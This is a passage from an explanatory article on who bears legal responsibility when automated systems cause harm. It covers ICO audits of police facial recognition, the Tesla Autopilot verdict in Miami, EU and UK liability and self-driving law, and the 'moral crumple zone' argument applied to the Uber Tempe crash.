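British inspectors under the 2024 Act will investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, as air accident investigators do, without deciding who is to blame. This should make staff more willing to talk. In the EU, makers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, once the postponed duties apply.

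A false alert from a police camera does not normally count as a data breach, so a force can stop the wrong person without having to tell the regulator. The regulator can order a force to stop using data unlawfully, but it has to learn of the problem first. In 2024 it used the same kind of order to make the leisure company Serco stop scanning employees' faces to record their working hours.

### What auditors found at the police

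That regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited police use of facial recognition in 2025 and 2026. The audits covered Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester, and South Wales and Gwent, which the ICO audited together and counts as one of five forces. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* calls the results mixed. The forces had generally identified a lawful basis for using the technology and collected no more data than they needed for live deployments, but "significant improvements are still needed".

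The auditors made 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The auditors found more problems with retrospective searches than with live cameras. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for searching the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what, so the auditors gave its retrospective searches only "limited" assurance. The audits were voluntary and covered data protection, and a good rating does not show that a deployment was necessary or that officers rejected false matches.

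The only outright stop came from a police force. According to the ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex paused its cameras before the audit after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, even though it had reported only one false match in 383,000 scans. It later revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume.

A separate audit of London's Metropolitan Police in November 2026 led to 29 more recommendations. All three that the ICO marked "urgent" concerned retrospective searches. Biometric Update reports that the force's data register did not list the national database separately, and that auditors couldn't confirm whether investigators met deadlines for deleting the pictures they used in searches.

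Some police forces don't know whether they may keep the photographs they search. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping pictures of people who had not been convicted. Merseyside Police has held back from using facial recognition because about 300,000 of its custody photographs are overdue for deletion. Searching them could make suspects of people whose pictures the force should no longer have.

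The Home Office says facial recognition catches "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition. London's police make roughly a thousand such arrests a year, and other forces, whose records are incomplete, make perhaps a few dozen more. Retrospective searches may account for the rest, but the police inspectorate found that forces don't collect the data needed to judge how well those searches work.

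The Home Office also points to Croydon, in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests in about six months and crime fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. The fall in crime is weaker evidence than the arrests that the cameras work, because crime may also have fallen in similar places without cameras.

Someone local would have to demand better records. The ICO recommends that police boards discuss facial recognition at every meeting, but only some do. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, Fraser Sampson (2026) argues that the more police can do with the technology, the more they must assure the public about what they aren't doing. He used to hold Webster's post and is now a director of Facewatch, so he has an interest in how the rules turn out. The boards are due to change in May 2028, when the government plans to abolish elected police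 and crime commissioners and give their work in England to mayors or council leaders, according to Nation.Cymru's *Future of Wales’s four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul*.

### A third of the blame for Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend were standing next to it. The crash killed Benavides and badly injured him.

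McGee accepted fault and settled with the families separately. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The families' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put McGee's share of the blame at 67% and Tesla's at 33%. It valued the families' losses at $129 million and added $200 million to punish Tesla, so the company owed

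$$0.33\times129+200\approx243\text{ million dollars}$$

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The verdict does not bind other courts, and Tesla had won earlier Autopilot trials. Still, the case shows that a warning to keep watching the road may not protect a company if a jury thinks the company's design or advertising encouraged drivers to look away.

The families also had trouble getting evidence. Tesla said it could not find some of the crash data, and an expert working for the families recovered it from the car's computer.

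### Europe's new liability rules

A new EU directive on product liability applies to products put on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

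The directive expressly treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety, so a car or robot that was safe when sold could become defective later. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer.

The directive helps a pedestrian hit by a driverless car more than someone whom police wrongly arrest. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not lost liberty or privacy.

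### Passengers in Britain

Under British law, the passenger in a self-driving car won't be held responsible for how it drives. Under a 2018 law, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was at fault. If a defect caused the accident, the insurer can then try to recover what it paid from the company responsible. The insurer can refuse or reduce payment to an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

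The 2024 Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. That person remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over when the car signals them to. The protection ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. Drivers need time to steer steadily again, so the length of that period could determine who faces prosecution after a crash.

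### When a police force is the user

Alvi Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police and from Hampshire Constabulary, whose officers arrested him. In English law a police force is liable for its officers' wrongful acts, so he doesn't need to sue the officers themselves or prove that the software was defective. An arrest is lawful if the officer reasonably suspects the person and has reason to think the arrest is necessary.

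If a court accepts that the investigators had reasonable suspicion from comparing the pictures themselves, any bias in the software may hardly affect the result. The force would then have a defence in the same human check that failed to protect Choudhury. The court could instead decide that a glance at two pictures was not enough, given how far Choudhury lived from the crime.

### Does the nearest human take the blame?

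The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the human operator closest to an accident, even when that person had little control over the machine. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots responded wrongly. Accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' errors, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

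The safety driver was the only person convicted over the Uber crash in Tempe, although the crash investigators had also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. In 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The driver could have watched the road and braked, so she had more control than Elish's argument suggests and deserved some of the blame. Elish is right about how the criminal courts divided that blame, since the people who designed a job that humans do badly were not charged. The company did face a civil claim, which it settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within weeks.

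The new British protection would not have helped the driver, because it covers only people in authorised self-driving cars. Someone supervising a car on test is still legally its driver, and so are the safety drivers now in Uber's cars in London.
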